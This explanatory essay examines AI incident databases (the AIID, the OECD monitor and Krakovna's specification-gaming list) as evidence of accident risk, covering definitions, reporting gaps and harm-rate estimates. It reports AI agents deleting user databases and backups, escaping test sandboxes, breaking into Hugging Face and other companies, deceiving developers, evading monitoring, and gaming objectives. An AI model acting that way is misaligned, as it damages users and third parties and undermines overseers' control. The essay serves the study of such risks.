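# AI incident databases as evidence about accident risk

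## What counts as an AI incident, and why public databases hold most of the record

An AI incident database records events in which artificial intelligence systems harmed people or property, or nearly did. Researchers most often cite the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI Incidents Monitor (AIM) of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. People who argue that AI systems already cause harm by behaving in unintended ways usually rely on one of these databases, or on a list of misbehaving research systems that the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna maintains. How well each of the three sources supports that argument depends on what its maintainers chose to count.

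On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which handles reservations and payments for car-rental businesses. A coding agent is a language model with permission to run commands as well as write code. This one was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026), the agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers try out changes. It reportedly used an access token with very broad permissions to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, along with the backups on that volume. Railway later helped recover data and patched its safeguards.

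In this field, the deletion is called an *incident* and each article about it a *report*. The AIID holds three reports under this incident's number. The deletion was also an *accident*, meaning harm from a system that behaved in a way its developers and users did not intend, because nobody at Cursor, Anthropic or PocketOS intended to delete the database. The public knows about it because PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote about it on social media and technology journalists then covered it.

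AIM also has an entry for this event, with a summary written by a language model. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) adds a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss", but omits the recovery that the AIID mentions. Neither entry is a good guide to the final extent of the damage, since both rely on press coverage, much of which relies on one unhappy customer's account.

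### The aviation precedent

The idea of filing AI failures in a shared database comes largely from aviation. In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, the paper that introduced the AIID, McGregor (2020) argued that companies keep repeating one another's mistakes with AI because they have no shared record of them. Aviation investigators study crashes and dangerous close calls, combine flight logs with expert findings about the machinery and the people, and enter the results in a database that others can search. McGregor reports that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, and attributes part of the decline to this practice.

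The aviation precedent is a better argument for keeping records of AI incidents than for expecting the same results from the existing ones. An aviation entry can draw on an investigation with access to flight data, while the entry for AI Incident 1469 draws on three news articles. Aviation researchers can also estimate how many incidents go unreported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a study which estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the US regulator's reporting systems. The equivalent share for AI is unknown. McGregor saw a further difficulty in that flights share a well-defined setting, while AI can turn up in any setting.

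Deaths per passenger mile also differs from a count of crashes because it accounts for *exposure*, the number of opportunities for a harm to occur, such as miles flown or conversations held with a chatbot. The *harm rate* is harm divided by exposure. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count of AI incidents depends on the harm rate, exposure and people's readiness to report, so the count can rise while each use of the technology gets safer.

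### Two definitions

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) gives the AIID's short definition of an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated." The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets out the current rules for applying it. "Alleged" means that editors record what public sources claim, without ruling on whether every claim is true. "Event" means that something has to have happened to someone in an identifiable setting, so a paper showing that a type of model is open to a theoretical attack goes into a separate category, the *issue*.

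Atherton and McGregor use a but-for test, under which an AI system is "implicated" unless the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without it. The system need not be the only cause. The PocketOS case easily meets this test, although the over-powerful token and the storage of backups on the same volume clearly mattered too.

A near-harm incident is a chain of events that could easily have caused harm if something outside the system had not stopped it. An event usually doesn't count if a safeguard simply worked as designed. For example, it is a near-harm incident when a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but not when the robot senses its own abnormal movement and shuts down normally.

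The OECD draws its main line elsewhere, between harm that has happened and harm that might. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to at least one of four harms:

- injury to people or damage to their health, including mental health;
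- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

Financial loss counts as harm to property, so the PocketOS case qualifies as an incident. The OECD defines an AI *hazard* as an event that could plausibly lead to one of these harms but has not yet done so. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards.

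The two schemes classify a case from a hospital in Henderson, Nevada, differently. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026), an AI system reportedly raised a sepsis alert for an older patient with a dialysis catheter, which triggered an urgent protocol that included intravenous fluids. A nurse objected that the fluids could dangerously overload the patient, and a physician ordered a different treatment. The AIID's editor logged the case as a near-harm episode, which the AIID counts as an incident. Under the OECD's definitions it is a hazard, because no harm occurred.

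The AIID's decision is debatable. Atherton and McGregor allow that an "AI system" may include human operators and the workflow around the software, and hospitals expect clinicians to overrule bad alerts. If the nurse counts as part of the system, the nurse was a safeguard that worked, and the case is closer to that of the robot that shuts itself down. The editor evidently saw the clinicians as separate from the system, which is probably the more natural view, but the definition allows either.

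The AIID counts the Nevada case as an incident. The OECD would class a near miss like this as a hazard, along with many of the bare risks that the AIID files as issues. The two projects' totals would therefore differ even if both worked from the same news.

Recorded dates can also mislead. The nurse, Adam Hart, described the episode in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026), "a few years" after it happened. The AIID's editor had no exact date and used the article's publication date instead, so the alert counts toward 2026 in yearly totals.

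### Accident and misuse

Neither definition requires the system to have malfunctioned. Perset and Aranda count deliberate misuse as a form of "use". Atherton and McGregor warn that "implicated" does not mean anyone has proved a technical defect, and they accept a deepfake scam as an incident even if the video generator worked as designed. Such a scam is *misuse*, in which a person sets out to do damage with a system and the system does what that person wants. In the PocketOS case, by contrast, the user wanted a routine job done and the system did something else.

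Someone looking for evidence about accidents therefore has to sort the entries before counting them. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups the 109 incidents that the AIID added from February to April 2026. The largest group was scams and consumer fraud with synthetic media, with 22 incidents. There were 16 incidents of political misinformation and influence operations, 11 of synthetic sexual abuse and harassment, and 5 cybersecurity cases, mostly adversarial. These four categories consist mainly of misuse and account for 54 of the 109 incidents, about half. Failures of software agents and workflow tools, including PocketOS, account for 7. Incidents involving vehicles, robots and clinical devices, including the sepsis alert, account for another 7.

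These proportions partly reflect where the editor searched. Atherton was running concentrated searches of news from the Balkans and Southeastern Europe at the time, and at least nine of the 22 scams came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria.

Some cases don't fit the division. If an attacker talks a customer-support chatbot into handing over someone's account, the attacker is misusing the system, and the system is also behaving in a way its developer never intended. For this reason, Atherton and McGregor treat misuse, failure and security as overlapping ways of looking at an incident. When a lawyer files a brief full of citations that a chatbot invented, the incident is closer to an accident, though the lawyer's carelessness is also a large part of the cause.

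### Why researchers depend on voluntary records

Wei and Heim examined nine US industries with long safety records, including nuclear power, rail and pharmaceuticals, and found that eight have incident reporting systems beyond independent databases. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, with separate channels for groups such as pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians. The AIID, by contrast, relies on public submissions and its own editors' research, and Wei and Heim note that most of its top contributors come from civil society.

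Legal duties to report AI incidents exist but are narrow. The European Union has two. One is in *Article 73* of the EU AI Act, which requires providers of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The bar for "serious" is high, and qualifying harms include death and grave damage to health. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the main obligations for high-risk systems. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for safety components in other products.

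Law firms differ on which obligations the delay covers. Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, says it applies to Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, of the Act, which would leave out Article 73, the incident-reporting article, because it is in a later chapter. Pinsent Masons, in *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal*, written before the final adoption, listed incident reporting among the high-risk obligations. The difference may matter little in practice, because Chapter III also contains the rules that determine which systems are "high-risk", and until those rules apply, Article 73 applies to hardly anyone.

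The EU's other reporting duty already applies. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", in effect the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Researchers gain little directly from either duty. Mengesha and colleagues observe that the reports go to different EU bodies, and that no authority has a mandate to combine them or share them with the public.

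The American state laws are narrower still. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, bind only a handful of frontier developers. According to Mengesha and colleagues, these laws cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events, and again do not require the reports to be made public. As of May 2026, they found no AI-specific reporting mandate anywhere else. Wei and Heim had also counted China, because a 2023 regulation there requires companies to report "illegal content" to the government. That duty concerns content more than accidents, which may explain the difference.

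The United States has only bills on AI incident reporting at the federal level. The *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), or H.R. 9333, would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set up a voluntary programme for reporting AI vulnerabilities and failures, with a national database. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, and no floor vote has been reported since. A separate bill would require developers of the most advanced models to notify the Commerce Department of dangerous capabilities, breaches and safety incidents, according to *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran.

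Most of these rules probably wouldn't cover the PocketOS deletion. A coding assistant is not an obvious "high-risk" system under the EU's categories, and a car-rental outage is far from a catastrophe. For ordinary AI accidents like this one, researchers depend on what people choose to make public. If Crane had kept quiet, there might be no public record of the deletion, and the Nevada alert came to light only because a nurse spoke to a magazine.

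### The three collections

Human editors compile the AIID, a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, from submitted reports and their own searches. The OECD's AIM, now called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, uses language models to collect and sort incidents from the news automatically. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* acknowledges that the monitor probably holds only a subset of what happens. Krakovna's list gathers examples of *specification gaming*, in which a system satisfies its literal objective without achieving what its designer wanted, like the simulated racing boat that circled for points and never finished the course. Most of its entries describe behaviour that researchers saw in experiments, where nobody got hurt. The AIID's editors would normally reject such cases because the failures occurred only in testing.

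## The AI Incident Database: what gets in and what stays out

Sean McGregor started building the AIID in late 2018. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large technology companies, opened it to the public in November 2020, and McGregor later co-founded the Responsible AI Collaborative to run it. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, recalls hoping that companies and governments would contribute their own incident data, but for the most part they haven't.

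Volunteers and editors compile the AI Incident Database. In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,460 incidents in the database and 5,866 submissions to it. 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of the submissions, and an unknown number of anonymous people had sent the rest. The newest incident number on the database's homepage was 1697 on 21 September and had passed 1840 by late November. These are serial numbers, so the true count may be slightly lower.

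### From submission to entry

Most contributors happen to read an article about an AI failure and send it in. A few search for such articles, using keyword alerts, language models or machine translation. A human editor then decides whether the article describes a distinct incident and whether the AIID already has it. If the incident is already in the database, the editor attaches the article to the existing entry as another report. If it is new, the editor assigns it a number, writes a title and description, chooses a date, and names the alleged developer, deployer and victims.

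The AI Incident Database's entry on a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, grew as new reports came out. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had entered its production systems. Five days later OpenAI said that the agent was its own, and that models in an internal test of hacking ability had escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. The entry, *Incident 1604*, includes both companies' statements among its twelve reports. The editor, Daniel Atherton, inferred the incident's date, 11 July, from Hugging Face's account. When Reuters reported that the agent had also compromised a customer of a second company, Atherton added the article to the same entry. The database has a separate entry for the discovery that OpenAI's agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to outside sites in 53 instances.

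Such grouping decisions affect the totals. The AI Incident Database's Incident 1633 covers 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet by Anthropic and OpenAI models during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, but three break-ins by Anthropic's models during the company's own tests each have a separate number. The database also accepts "variants", which are repeats of a known incident with the same causes, harms and AI system, and keeps them under the original number. This avoids hundreds of near-identical entries, but it makes the number of incidents a poor guide to how often a particular failure happens.

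### Three ways of classifying an incident

The AIID allows several classification schemes at once because reasonable people will classify the same incident differently, as McGregor (2021) wrote in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents*. The first came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, whose students applied it to every incident then in the database. It mainly covers harm, including who suffered it and whether it fell unequally on people of different races. A later version separates tangible harm, such as injury or property damage, from intangible harm, such as discrimination, and records whether the harm can be traced directly to the AI system's behaviour.

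The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy is about causes. Annotators record the system's purpose, the technology it used and the technical failure that probably led to the harm. For the PocketOS deletion, they might enter automated software work as the goal and a large language model as the method. The failure is harder to name because the public account doesn't explain why the model deleted anything. The taxonomy allows for this by separating known causes from potential ones. It is the most useful of the three schemes for studying accidents, but also the hardest to complete from news articles.

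The AI Incident Tracker, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses a language model to read the AIID's reports and rate each incident on 13 types of harm, with five levels of severity. This makes it possible to chart the whole database, provided the ratings are consistent. To check this, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers.

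Human raters are not very consistent either. Mengesha and colleagues asked three people to judge which of a sample of AIID incidents involved an autonomous vehicle causing injury or damage. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Agreement averaged 0.56 among the people and 0.69 between a language model and the people. With so few raters, the difference between the two scores means little, but 0.56 is modest for a question that sounds easy.

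### What 109 new entries contain

Atherton sorted the 109 incidents added from February to April 2026 into eleven groups by kind of harm. The right-hand column below, which is not part of Atherton's breakdown, gives a rough judgement of whether each group consists mainly of accidents or of misuse.

| Group | Incidents | Example | Mainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer scams with synthetic media | 22 | Fake video of a cardiologist selling a blood-pressure product | Misuse |
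| Political misinformation and influence operations | 16 | Fake profiles boosting a Bulgarian party's posts | Misuse |
| Privacy, identity and likeness | 12 | Robot vacuums exposing camera and home-mapping data | Mixed |
| Sexual abuse and harassment | 11 | Fake nude images used for extortion | Misuse |
| Errors in legal, policy and news documents | 10 | Invented references in South Africa's draft AI policy | Accident |
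| Chatbots and AI companions | 9 | Chatbot reportedly reinforcing a user's delusions | Mixed |
| Policing and public services | 7 | Woman jailed for months after a reported face-recognition error | Mixed |
| Vehicles, robots and clinical devices | 7 | Delivery robot stuck on a railway line and hit by a train | Accident |
| Agents and workflow software | 7 | Agent deleting a folder with 15 years of family photos | Accident |
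| Cybersecurity | 5 | Malicious add-ons stealing login details | Misuse |
| Gambling and profiling | 3 | Targeted marketing to vulnerable gamblers | Neither |

The clearest accidents are in the two groups for agents and physical systems, which together hold 14 of the 109 incidents, or 13%. Adding the document errors, the chatbot cases and the policing cases brings the total to 40, or 37%, but that is too high because some of those cases are plainly not accidents. In one of the "document errors", a man allegedly faked a text message to get his ex-girlfriend jailed. The accident share of this batch is therefore probably between an eighth and a third, so treating the AIID's total as a count of accidents overstates the number several times over.

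Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a much larger sample. In *Whose Risks Count?*, they merged the AIID with AIM and a third public collection and removed duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents. They classed 43% as the work of malicious actors and 13% as failures of AI system safety. Their scheme puts false or misleading output in a separate category, so the 13% also leaves out some accidents.

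Some of the 109 incidents added from February to April happened earlier. They include a scam video of the footballer Luka Modrić from 2023 and a sinus operation in 2022, in which a navigation system allegedly misled the surgeon and the patient had a stroke. Atherton's roundups give 108 new incidents for November to January, 109 for February to April and 148 for May to July. Part of the last increase could come from editors adding older incidents rather than from a rise in harm.

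### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an incident must pass to enter a public database. Someone has to detect the harm and attribute it to AI. A record of it has to exist and survive, and someone has to disclose it. The database has to capture the report, and the event has to fall within its scope. The losses compound, so if each filter let through, purely for illustration, 80% of the events that reached it, about 26% of all events would enter the database.

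Even the companies that build AI systems sometimes fail to detect incidents. The earliest of the three Anthropic break-ins happened in April 2026. According to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), neither Anthropic nor the companies its models had broken into knew about any of them until Anthropic reviewed its records in July. Harms that build up slowly are even harder to notice because they don't stand out on any single day.

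Because an incident must be attributed to an AI system, the database misses cases in which the victims never learn that one was involved. Mengesha and colleagues imagine a country where few people speak English and a credit-scoring model lowers the scores of everyone in certain postcodes. Each applicant sees only a refusal. Nobody has the money to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model before anyone identifies the pattern.

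In early September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that AI agents had made roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German programming wiki that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. The pages had since been deleted, and the researchers rebuilt them from the site's edit history, without which the AI Incident Database might have no entry for the episode. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The database's *DSEWiki* page dates the incident to 24 May, more than three months before the public heard of it.

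Which incidents enter the database depends on what its contributors read. In 2021 McGregor warned that most contributors lived in the English-speaking world, and that staff at the Partnership on AI's member organisations had supplied much of the early data. McGregor cited this as a major reason Google, Facebook and Amazon ranked among the most-reported companies. The effect of reading habits is also clear in Atherton's searches of the Balkan press, which turned up scams that had been public for a year or more.

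The AIID excludes failures that stay inside a test. This rule is harder to apply now that tests can reach the internet. The AIID accepted Incident 1633 even though the UK institute found no real-world harm from the 19 actions involved. That seems right, because some of the agents reportedly tried to trick real software developers into accepting malicious code.

The AI Incident Database is more likely to include harm that is sudden, dramatic and obviously AI-related, and that affects people who speak English and can make themselves heard. Among accidents, a robotaxi crash or a wiped database gets in easily, while a medical model that is slightly wrong about thousands of patients probably does not.

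### Why companies keep quiet

Companies know the most about how their own systems fail, but McGregor thinks they seldom share it because of liability. Under US tort law, a person who sues for damages must show harm, and a company's incident log is a written list of harms that a court can order it to hand over. The risk is growing, as in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar lawsuits pending. Many companies collect bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". McGregor advises companies to have in-house lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements, so that engineers can learn from them without adding to the company's liability.

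McGregor has consulted widely on incident reporting, but this argument rests on incentives, and embarrassment would explain much of the silence just as well. The Anthropic case is also some evidence against it, because Anthropic voluntarily disclosed break-ins that the victims had not noticed. Anonymity may make companies more willing to report in either case. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a separate list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which includes 21 cases from Anthropic's published safety reports, 3 from an OpenAI blog post and 2 that companies shared on condition of anonymity.

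US securities law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission to describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, which allows a rare test of what companies reveal when they have to. Allmendinger and colleagues studied 1,901 incidents for which a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event. They sorted the incidents and the companies' stated risks into the same 24 risk types, using language models for most of the sorting, and looked for matches.

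For half of the incidents, the company had disclosed no risk of that type, either before or after. Disclosure was more common than average for accidents. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk type for 67% of system failures, which include errors, unreliable behaviour and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Tesla had warned investors in advance about the type of risk behind 93% of its incidents, most of which involved driver assistance.

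However, companies reported the incident itself in their filings, rather than just giving a general warning, in only 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%), so researchers can't use these filings to fill the gaps in the AIID. The sample also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private companies during the period studied. And because every incident in the sample had already reached a public database, the study can't show how many incidents never reached one.

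### The AI companies' disclosures of 2026

AI companies' disclosures allow a rough check of the AIID's coverage. Mills reported for Axios on 26 September (*Scoop*, 2026) that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of recent episodes in which models had behaved in ways that evaluators would consider problematic. Broadly, the models had worked around restrictions, left their test environments or tried to avoid monitoring. Some episodes occurred in tests and others in the real world.

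Most of these episodes would not meet the AIID's definition of an incident, so the gap between their number and the fewer than 2,000 incidents in the AIID does not show that the database misses nearly everything. Most are not known to have caused real-world harm, many of the attempts failed, and in some tests the companies were deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. Mills gives the example of Anthropic's model Opus 5.5, which tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where the task couldn't be solved any other way. Companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs, so even small percentages produce very large numbers of episodes.

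The AIID covers the cases that became public well. Mills mentions the Hugging Face break-in, the leaked user images and a breach of an Australian government website, and the AIID has entries for all three. Its *AI agent system developers* page also lists the three Anthropic break-ins, a similar case at Meta, and OpenAI agents that reportedly flooded a software registry with malicious packages. The editors seem to find serious cases involving famous companies once they are in the news.

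Outsiders cannot check how many harmful episodes remain among the tens of thousands. OpenAI told the trade publication ITPro that it was ranking cases for review by severity and impact on third parties (*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). That is a sensible order, but it leaves the company to decide what counts as severe. After the wiki episode, OpenAI also promised to publish a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what developers intended. How much the framework adds to the public record will depend on its threshold for reporting.

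### What a partial record is good for

Mengesha and colleagues argue that an incomplete database still sets a lower bound on harm, since the true amount can't be smaller than the amount recorded. The bound is only approximate, because the AIID records allegations and some of them will be wrong. For most kinds of harm, though, unreported cases surely outnumber false ones.

Records can also warn other developers, which was McGregor's original purpose and doesn't require the database to be complete. The AIID now has at least eight entries from 2026 in which a coding or desktop agent reportedly deleted or reset something its user wanted to keep. The agents ran on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In three of the entries, the agent also destroyed what the user needed to recover the data: the backups at PocketOS, the database snapshots at a company called DataTalks.Club, and the version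 history of a project with about 48,000 files. A developer who reads those three entries has good reason to keep backups where the agent's credentials don't give it access, regardless of how many similar deletions went unreported.

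## The OECD AI Incidents Monitor: whether counts can become rates

In spring 2026 Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM, which had over six times as many incidents as the AIID. Software finds and files them all, so AIM doesn't depend on volunteers coming across the relevant articles. These totals alone can't show whether AI systems are becoming more dangerous. That requires a harm rate, which needs a sound count of harms and a measure of exposure. AIM's count has known faults, and AIM doesn't measure exposure.

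### How the pipeline works

AIM gets its news from Event Registry, a platform that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same occurrence into "events". AIM takes only the events that carry an AI-related tag, such as "machine learning" or "self-driving car". The OECD estimates that there are about 1,000 of these a day.

Language models then sort the events. As of September 2025, the OECD was using three OpenAI models for this. GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o labels each remaining event an incident, a hazard or unrelated. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the most common label among the articles becomes the event's final label. If GPT-4o has labelled an event an incident, but two of its three articles describe only a hazard, AIM files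 it as a hazard. If none of the articles describes an incident or a hazard, AIM discards the event.

The third model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and its severity. It uses three articles from different outlets, and AIM selects these by each outlet's ranking in its own country. Finally, to check for duplicates, AIM finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

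All three models are old by late-2026 standards, and the OECD may have since replaced them. New models would probably separate incidents from hazards slightly differently, which would change the totals.

AIM generates each summary when it adds the entry, which may be why its account of the PocketOS deletion doesn't mention that data was later recovered. The OECD doesn't check the news reports independently, and it warns users to expect errors and omissions.

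In 2025 the OECD introduced a common reporting framework, a standard set of fields for describing an incident so that countries can compare cases. AIM already fills in some of these fields, including industry and affected stakeholders. The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly using the framework, and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

### Why the totals are unreliable

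AIM adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD acknowledges that articles published later are likely to end up as a separate event. The search for duplicates should catch some of these, but a report of a lawsuit may not look much like a report from a year earlier of the death that led to it.

Incidents are often reported long after they happen. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, studied 75 self-driving incidents in the AIID and found an average delay of 170 days between the event and the report. A human editor can attach a late article to the right entry, as Atherton did when Reuters found another victim of the Hugging Face break-in, but AIM could easily have created a new entry for it.

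AIM also picks up many *composite narratives*, which are stories about a pattern or trend that a database stores as single events. Abraham and colleagues describe how one arose. An AIID blog post called deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later the Guardian ran an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". An automated monitor that stored that article as an incident would count earlier frauds again.

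The same problem affects anyone who merges databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, combines AIM, the AIID and a third collection. The paper says its totals should be read as counts of reported incidents, because one product can generate many incidents and the databases may record related events separately.

Comparing years is also difficult. The OECD selected incidents with older machine-learning techniques until November 2024 and has used language models since then. It is relabelling the earlier entries with the new method, but until it finishes, any chart that spans November 2024 mixes counts made by two methods. Even after relabelling, events that the old software rejected will be missing unless the OECD searches the old news again.

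Even the monitor's current daily output is unclear. On the same page, the OECD says that AIM's analysis yields around 10 incidents or hazards a day and that AIM detects 30 a day on average. Grouping might explain the difference, but the OECD doesn't say so.

### Incidents as a share of AI news

The OECD's *AI Incidents* overview refers to an "exponential increase" in incidents. On AIM's front page, the OECD says that incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have "gone down as a share of all AI news". Both can be true. For example, if AIM found 100 incidents among 10,000 AI news events in one year and 200 among 40,000 in the next, the number of incidents would have doubled while their share fell from 1% to 0.5%.

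The falling share means that reports of harm have grown more slowly than AI coverage in general, which is a useful correction to alarming charts. But it isn't a harm rate, because news coverage is a poor measure of exposure. Stories about share prices, data centres and new laws add to the total even if nobody uses AI systems more often. Journalists also lose interest in familiar failures. The hundredth lawyer to cite an invented case gets less coverage than the first, so the share could fall even if lawyers made the mistake just as often. The OECD accurately describes AIM as an "automated media discourse monitor".

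The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts AIM's material into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes have taken up a growing share of the coverage, some a declining share, and others have come and gone. A theme with a declining share may still be getting more coverage. If a theme fell from 20% to 10% of the coverage while total coverage tripled, its coverage would have grown by 50%.

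Part of the growth is in reports of malicious use rather than accidents. TIME, reporting on a tool that sorts incidents by type of risk, found that reports of malicious actors using AI had grown the most, rising eightfold since 2022. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025.

Figures on how many people and companies use AI come closer to measuring exposure. According to *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a December 2026 OECD guest post, the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. Even if nothing had become more dangerous, one would therefore expect incidents among firms to roughly double over those two years. The measure is still crude, because a firm that tries a chatbot once a week counts the same as one that runs thousands of agents.

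### A worked example: chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues tried to calculate a harm rate for one kind of failure. They asked how often chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm when people in the United States bring up the subject, and they compared 2024 with 2025.

AIM's matching entries rose nearly tenfold, from 8 for 2024 to 77 for 2025, but after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and composite narratives, 1 separate case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025. The AIID had fewer duplicates, but its 12 matching entries for 2025 included three composite narratives. A language model's estimates of the number of harms behind each AIID entry totaled between 10,014 and 110,025 for the year. Nearly all of these came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other about chatbot personas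 that promote harm.

Since neither database could provide a usable count, the researchers built an estimate from other sources:

1. They started with the number of people using ChatGPT each week, the share of those users who are American (about 18%) and ChatGPT's share of traffic to the main AI services. This gave about 34 million weekly US chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
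2. OpenAI had reported that around 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that to all chatbots gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. This is the exposure.
3. OpenAI had also published test results on how well its models handle such conversations. From these, the researchers estimated that 60% of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gave about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

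| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 |
| Separate cases among them | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated exposure (conversations) | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harm rate | 0.60 | 0.33 |

On these figures, total harm rose by two-thirds while the harm rate fell by 44%. The 2025 rate is about 0.56 of the 2024 rate. (Mengesha and colleagues print this calculation as 3/1.7 = 0.55, with the fraction upside down. Harm grew about 1.7-fold and exposure threefold, so it should be 1.7/3.)

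To allow for error, the researchers ran a simulation that assumed each harm estimate could be off by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. It gave a 58.6% probability that the problem was "mitigating", meaning that exposure was growing while the harm rate fell, and a 9.8% probability that it was "escalating", meaning that the harm rate was rising. The remaining 31.6% was "unclassifiable", meaning that the trends were too flat to show a clear direction. These probabilities are less precise than they look because the two error factors are rough guesses.

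The result also depends heavily on OpenAI's tests of its own models. The number of users has no effect on the 2024 harm rate, which is the 60% that the researchers assumed. For 2025, user numbers only determine how much weight each part of the year gets. The estimated improvement therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI's tests, which the researchers extended to every other company's chatbots. That is a big assumption, because OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, and as of May 2026 Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini. Companion chatbots such as Character.AI, which are popular with teenagers, tend to agree with their users, so they may well have improved less.

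The absolute numbers are probably also too high, because OpenAI ran its tests on "challenging" conversations and its models presumably do better on easier ones. Mengesha and colleagues argue that a stable bias of this kind largely cancels out when comparing two years, which is a good reason to trust the direction of the trend more than the absolute numbers. Their estimate is still more informative than the jump in AIM's count from 8 to 77, which would have suggested that chatbots were rapidly getting worse.

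### Self-driving cars

California's reporting rules let researchers calculate a harm rate for self-driving cars instead of guessing it. Every company that tests these cars on the state's public roads must report any collision within ten days and its total autonomous mileage every year, or face penalties. Dividing collisions by miles gives the rate, though it includes collisions that were another driver's fault.

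These records also show that the number of news reports is a poor guide to the number of crashes. Abraham and colleagues compared California's collision reports with self-driving incidents in the AIID from January 2019 to February 2025. The AIID recorded at most 4 incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Allowing for reporting delays of up to six months raised it only to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

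The researchers then used a set of rules to classify each month by whether the risk was rare, growing, persistent or under control, first with the AIID's data and then with the state's. The two classifications agreed 15% of the time, compared with about 10% expected by chance. AIM also depends on the news, so it would probably have similar trouble.

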